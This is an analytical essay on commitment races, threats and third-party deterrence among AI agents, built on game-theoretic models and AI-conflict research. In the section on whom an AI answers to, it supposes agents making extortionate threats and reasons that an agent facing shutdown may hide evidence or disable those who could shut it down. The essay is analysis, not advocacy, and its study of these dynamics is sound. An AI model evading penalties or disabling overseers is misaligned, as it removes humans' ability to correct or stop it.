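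That reputation did not produce restraint. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflicts sped up when both sides were highly credible. A possible reason, based on Fearon's model, is that when neither side will give in, credible threats only make both expect a fight, which gives each more reason to strike first.

No model ever chose to concede or withdraw in any of Payne's scenarios, although some reduced the level of violence. In some scenarios, a leader who backed down risked losing one ally after another. Those allies are an audience that punishes retreat, so they should make a leader more reluctant to concede. But the models never conceded even without that risk, so the allies could at most have changed how far the models escalated.

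The allies also existed only in the scenario described to the two players. They could not send troops, impose sanctions or refuse to support an unprovoked attack, as real allies might. An aggressor in these games had to consider only its opponent's response, because no third state could join the other side.

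## Threats and commitments between AI systems when third parties can react

Today's language-model agents can make a threat, but usually nothing forces them to carry it out. Future AI systems might bind themselves by changing their own code, or by handing a negotiation to a successor that cannot back down, and then prove to others that they have done so. An agent with this ability could commit to an excessive demand, leaving the other side to accept it or fight.

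### The race to commit first

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if giving in is then the better option, and it threatens anyone it expects to give in. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the other does. For example, in the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other must then swerve or crash.

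A commitment puts pressure on another agent only if that agent learns of it before making its own, regardless of which commitment is made earlier. Two agents can therefore each commit without knowing about the other's commitment. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that both resolve to punish bullies severely but have slightly different ideas of what counts as an unfair demand. When they meet years later, they go to war, although both only wanted to protect themselves.

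The Center on Long-Term Risk (2026), a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, gives a simpler case in its agenda on safe Pareto improvements. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each learns of the other's move only after a delay, when their demands already total 120%.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how agents might get into this position. Before two agents bargain, each chooses a program, a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if bargaining fails. A program can respond to the other agent's program. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise insist on half and fight if he refuses.

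Until two agents, Alice and Bob, settle on their programs, each can commit to part of one, spend longer thinking, or open and close the channels through which it would learn about the other's commitments. Alice can protect herself by closing her channel, because Bob has less reason to commit to a high demand if she won't learn of it in time to be influenced. But Bob may close his channel too. Once both know each other's programs, they split the resource if their demands are compatible. If not, each does whatever its program prescribes for a failed negotiation, which may mean fighting.

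In DiGiovanni's model, agents can mispredict each other and end up in a war that neither wanted. Only two agents interact at a time, which he acknowledges leaves out reputation. He lists whether third parties are watching among the things that programs could still take into account.

Kokotajlo thinks reputation usually limits bullying when little is at stake, since someone who gives in once invites more demands. He doubts it would work as well on powerful AI systems. They could make more devastating threats, some would be harder to retaliate against, and an AI might not believe that other powerful agents are around to exploit it if it shows weakness. He describes these conjectures as weakly held.

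### Adding three bystanders

Suppose two AI agents would ordinarily split 100 units of computing time equally. One commits to demanding 70, and the other accepts because fighting would leave it with less than 30. The aggressor gains 20, but it also trades with three bystanders, and its trade with each is worth 8 units to it. If all three stop trading, it loses 24 and ends up 4 worse off. If one keeps trading because it cannot see what happened or sides with the aggressor, the aggressor loses only 16 and ends up 4 better off.

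The aggressor also has to believe that the bystanders will do what they say. If it thinks each has an 80% chance of stopping, it expects to lose 19.2 and makes the demand anyway. The chance has to be above 83% to deter it.

Bystanders can punish an aggressor by refusing to trade with it, but each then gives up the profit from that trade, say 3. Once the aggressor has locked in its demand, refusing can no longer help the target, so a bystander that cares only about consequences will keep trading. Its threat to stop is credible only if it has bound itself in advance.

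Conditional programs offer a way to commit to cooperation. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Effective Altruism Foundation, 2019) describes an idea that Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma submit programs that can read each other's code. If both submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else, neither can gain by submitting a different one, even though they play only once.

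Each bystander could similarly adopt a program that stops trading with anyone who locks in more than half, but only if the other two bystanders have the same rule. Unlike Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's punishers, the bystanders don't need a burdensome signal to show that they will punish, because they can read one another's code. Each knows that two punishers are not enough to deter the aggressor, so none can leave the punishing to the others. If the aggressor reads the programs and holds back, nobody has to give up any trade.

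With a fourth bystander, any three would be enough to deter the aggressor, and each would prefer to be the one who stays out. The four could agree to punish only if all of them take part, but then a single holdout would remove the deterrent.

The race to commit can also start again between the aggressor and the bystanders. The aggressor may commit to its demand, and to keeping it under any punishment, before the bystanders adopt their rule. The table shows what each side ends up with if the target accepts the demand. For the bystanders, it shows the change from what they get in ordinary trade.

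| Order of commitments | Aggressor | Target | Three bystanders together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystanders commit first, and the aggressor knows | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Aggressor commits first, and the bystanders know | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Both commit before learning what the other has done | 46 | 30 | −9 |

Bystanders have one advantage in this race because they can adopt a standing rule before any dispute begins. They can also refuse to look at an aggressor's commitments until their own are in place. But a developer could build an agent that ignores punishment from the start. And if both sides refuse to look at each other's commitments, they are more likely to end up in the last row, where everyone is worse off than under an equal split.

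Automatic punishment can also hit the wrong agent. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board, after its operators trusted the system instead of overriding it. They also warn that commitments triggered by a few agents could cascade through a network. If the bystanders' rule required them to stop trading with anyone who kept trading with the aggressor, one false report could cut off many innocent agents.

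### Checking what others have committed to

Reading an agent's code may not reveal what the agent will do. The Effective Altruism Foundation gives the example of two robots that read each other's programs and then press buttons to make their moves. A robot's program is little evidence of its move unless the other robot can verify that the program controls the finger pressing the button.

A more basic difficulty, which Leskelä points out in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, is that AI systems built from large neural networks may be as opaque to one another as people are. She considers two ways such agents could help each other check commitments.

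Several agents could jointly build an arbitrator, a much more capable system that examines an agent and reports whether that agent intends to do what it promises. If the builders are about equally capable and watch one another, none can easily bias the result. In the example, an arbitrator could convince the aggressor that the bystanders' threats are genuine. The target, which stands to lose 20, would have good reason to help pay for the arbitrator.

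But the arbitrator would have to keep growing to stay ahead of the agents it judges, and might still fail. Leskelä notes that no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, even though human brains are far larger. The arbitrator might also use more resources than the agents gain from trusting one another, although they might need it only during an unstable early period.

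Agents could also rely on chains of trust. If A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because of their history together, A and C can verify an agreement through B. Similarly, an aggressor that cannot assess a bystander directly might believe an intermediary that can. This would probably take fewer resources than building an arbitrator, but Leskelä considers its connection to practical scenarios weak. A and C would also depend on B's honesty.

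Leskelä expects verification to favour cooperation over extortion, because the target of a threat can refuse to take part in checking it. A kidnapper can't hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract that obliges him to kill his hostages. Agents could also forbid arbitrators from verifying extortionate threats. However, a bystander's warning is a threat too, and an aggressor may refuse to have it checked. Bystanders may therefore do better with a mechanism simple enough for outsiders to understand, such as a platform rule that cancels an offender's access automatically.

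### Whether capable agents would avoid the race

A sufficiently capable target might deter excessive demands without help from bystanders. If it considers a demand for 50 fair and the aggressor demands 70, it can accept with probability just under five sevenths, or about 71%. If a refusal leaves the aggressor with nothing, the aggressor expects to get slightly less than 50. An aggressor that foresees this has no reason to demand 70.

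*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that superintelligent agents need not rush to commit, because each could think for as long as it likes, provided that it commits before looking at the other's commitment. The post also proposes a rule to limit the damage if their demands overlap. Suppose each agent wants 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. Under the same rule, two demands for 60% leave each agent with only 20%, so the rule limits the damage only when the disagreement is small.

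The post's author later found a possible flaw. An agent that otherwise refuses ultimatums might yield to an opponent that issued one without knowing about this exception. Yielding avoids a fight and does not seem to encourage other ultimatums. But if agents reason this way, those that commit blindly may still win, and the race to commit may return.

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall but objects to several arguments for being confident that they will. Agents, at least those with extreme preferences or beliefs, may judge a war worth risking even if it ends up leaving everyone worse off. Agents may also agree that fighting is wasteful but insist on different settlements. Conditional commitments help them avoid overlooking obvious possibilities, but each agent still has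 an incentive to limit how much its decision depends on the other's.

The disagreement is largely about whether agents that develop separately will have similar enough ideas of fairness. If the aggressor sincerely thinks it deserves 70, it may regard the target's occasional refusals as bullying and punish them. Third parties could help by enforcing a common standard, such as an equal split, but they may disagree about the standard too, as DeScioli's observers could.

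The Center on Long-Term Risk looks for ways to make failed bargaining less destructive, even if agents never agree on what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. For instance, they could keep the same demands but agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Because failure would then hurt less, an agent might demand more, so others would have reason to take part only if it kept its demands the same. The Center thinks AIs will probably adopt such methods by default, but worries that hasty commitments could rule them out.

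### Penalties for breaking a safety pledge

AI developers can also make commitments that third parties enforce. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two teams racing for a large prize. A team that skips safety precautions moves faster but may cause a disaster that wipes out its gains.

If careless teams are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, both teams do best by being careless when the chance of disaster is below 33%. When the chance is above 78%, teams that copy whoever is doing well end up being careful. Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off if both were careful, but competition makes them careless.

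Punishing every careless team can help when the risk is moderate, but it can also discourage worthwhile risk-taking when the risk is low, and people may not know the level of risk in advance. Han and colleagues therefore let teams pledge to take precautions and punished only those that broke the pledge, with either the other team or an outside institution slowing them down. Both versions reduced carelessness at moderate risk without discouraging it at low risk. Teams had a reason to pledge because some careful teams took precautions only with partners who had also pledged.

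In the model, enforcement by the other team works less well when punishing slows that team a lot. In one case, punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, while an honest team moves at 1. If punishing slows the honest team by 0.3, it still moves faster than the cheat. If punishing slows it by 1, it stops, and some cheats survive. An outside institution avoids this problem because it is not in the race, but the model assumes that it detects and punishes every violation, and so does not address why a third party would act.

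Agents could likewise pledge not to lock in excessive demands and accept a penalty for breaking the pledge, but an agent that plans to extort others could decline to pledge. Exempting such an agent from punishment makes less sense here than in the development race, where careless development can benefit everyone if the risk is low, because extortion harms its target whether or not the extortionist has pledged.

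### Who an AI system answers to

An AI agent may have several audiences that want different things. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, its users can switch to another product, regulators can restrict its use, and other AIs can refuse to deal with it. Suppose a company's negotiating agent threatens a supplier and then backs down. The agent suffers an audience cost if the company replaces it with one that carries out its threats, and a belligerence cost if the developer retrains it for making threats at all. Users who profit from the threats may not want to punish the agent for them.

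A penalty deters an agent only if it interferes with something the agent is trying to achieve. Losing access to a platform matters to an agent that needs the platform, and shutdown matters to an agent with work left to do, even if it doesn't fear shutdown itself. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing its task, and an attack would raise this to 95% but carries a 10% risk of shutdown before the agent finishes. Attacking would give it a 0.9 × 95%, or 85.5%, chance of success, so it does better to hold back. If nobody can shut it down until the task is complete, the attack is worthwhile.

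Retraining deters an agent that wants to keep its current goals. It doesn't deter an agent that is indifferent to being changed, but it could still prevent another attack by altering that agent's behaviour. A fine falls on the company that deployed the agent, which gives the company a reason to choose a more restrained agent or supervise its agent more closely. This helps only if the company can control what the agent does.

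Making an agent care about penalties also gives it a reason to evade them. An agent that would lose a great deal by being shut down has a reason to avoid attacking, but once it has attacked, it has the same reason to hide the evidence or disable whoever could shut it down.

### Knowing which agent attacked

Penalties on an AI agent may achieve little if it can come back under another name. Suppose an aggressor gains 20 units, and three bystanders each respond by withholding 1 unit of trade a week for eight weeks. If the aggressor returns with a new identity after three weeks, it loses only 9 units. The bystanders would have to recognise it for at least seven weeks to deter it.

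Unique identifiers would help only if an agent could not easily get a new one. Hammond and colleagues also want to monitor the people and companies that deploy agents, since they might claim to run one kind of agent while running another. Cryptographic methods could help by proving which model produced an output.

A deposit would reduce the advantage of changing names. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses a similar idea for states, which would place assets in escrow and lose them if they broke a commitment. A platform could require every new agent to deposit more than 20 before it traded. Someone would still have to decide when an agent had forfeited its deposit, and honest newcomers might be unable to afford one.

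When an AI system runs as many copies, it is harder for bystanders to decide whom to punish. If one of 100 copies attacks and bystanders shun only that copy, the other 99 can keep pursuing the same goal. Shunning all 100 would restore the deterrent, because copies that share a goal would care about each other's losses. But if the copies work for 100 unrelated users, shunning them all would punish users who had nothing to do with the attack.

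### Bystanders that share a model

Hammond and colleagues warn that a few leading models might make decisions for vast numbers of agents that look diverse. An aggressor that fools one model may then fool every bystander that runs on it. Suppose a misleading message has a 30% chance of persuading a model that the aggressor did nothing wrong, and that different models respond independently. If each bystander that punishes imposes a penalty of 8, deterrence requires three punishers.

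| Bystanders | Chance that deterrence fails if all share a model | Chance that it fails if each runs on a different model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 66% |
| 5 | 30% | 16% |

When bystanders use different models, deterrence is weaker if punishment requires all of them, because the aggressor has to fool only one, but stronger if punishment can succeed without some of them. The table probably understates the danger of a shared model, because an aggressor with its own copy could test messages in private until it found one that worked.

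A shared model makes it easier for bystanders to coordinate. Tennenholtz's program cooperates with exact copies of itself, and agents running on the same model could meet a similar condition more easily than unrelated agents. Developers who want punishment to be coordinated and hard to manipulate might use different models to judge whether an offence has occurred and a simple common rule to decide how to respond.

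### Bribes and threats against bystanders

Conditional punishment is vulnerable to bribery. If three bystanders punish independently, an aggressor that bribes one of them still loses 16 from the other two's punishment, so it can pay a bribe of up to 4. If it bribes all three, it can pay each up to 6.7. But if the bystanders have agreed to punish only together, one open defection releases the other two from the agreement, so the aggressor can offer a single bystander almost 20.

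A bribe cannot change an irreversible commitment, so an aggressor will try to bribe bystanders before they commit. A small bribe may be enough, since a bystander that doesn't punish also keeps the 3 it would have lost in trade. The others could threaten to stop trading with any bystander that fails to punish, as a metanorm would require, but they would need a reason to carry out that threat too.

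A threat may suit the aggressor better than a bribe, because the aggressor pays nothing if the bystander gives in. If bystanders must agree unanimously before they act, the aggressor has to frighten only one of them. Extra bystanders who are ready to step in would make both bribes and threats less useful.

An aggressor could also threaten an arbitrator. Leskelä's safeguard is that several agents build the arbitrator together, but she also suggests that it could grow by collecting resources from those that benefit from it. A large contributor might then influence its decisions by threatening to withhold those resources. The prospect of future fees kept Milgrom, North and Weingast's judge honest, but it would not protect an arbitrator that received most of its fees from the aggressor.

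### When an aggressor no longer needs the others

All these arrangements depend on third parties still being able to hurt the aggressor. If the aggressor learns to produce most of what it used to buy, and the value of its trade with each of the three bystanders falls from 8 to 6, together they can take only 18 from it. The aggressor then gains by making the demand even if every bystander sees it and punishes.

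Patell and Guest examine an extreme form of this problem. They ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if powerful AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. They stress that such an advantage may be impossible, but rivals who feared it might still start a war to prevent it. The United States would therefore have a reason to promise in advance not to threaten their survival.

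Audience costs would give that promise little support. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. States normally hold one another to account through repeated dealings. But a state with a decisive advantage might dominate the others or care less about how they treated it, so Patell and Guest argue that international audience costs could become negligible.

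They expect a state that destroyed its reputation to lose something, because it would have to rule as a tyrant. It might prefer to keep its good name and prosper by outgrowing and out-innovating its rivals. But they think this loss would probably be too small to make a promise of restraint credible by itself.

A state's good behaviour before it gains overwhelming power is not very reassuring. Its intentions may change once it has that power, and if it already plans to exploit its advantage, it has every reason to appear restrained until then. A state also cannot show that it is peaceful by sinking costs, since an aggressive state would gain even more from avoiding a preventive war and would be willing to spend just as much. Leskelä similarly argues that when stakes rise over time, most AI systems would behave honestly while the stakes were low, whatever they intended to do later. An agent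 that could eliminate its rivals would also have few future dealings to protect.

Patell and Guest consider escrow more promising because it doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval, but the deposit would have to be worth more than the state could gain by breaking its promise. They also discuss building AI systems that could not or would not help threaten other countries' survival. Rivals would find this very hard to verify, since they would have to be sure no secret system existed.

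The promise would be easier to believe if rivals were unsure that a decisive advantage was possible, or expected it to be temporary. Slightly more confidence in the promise might then be enough to prevent a war, and the restraint would only have to last until the rivals caught up.
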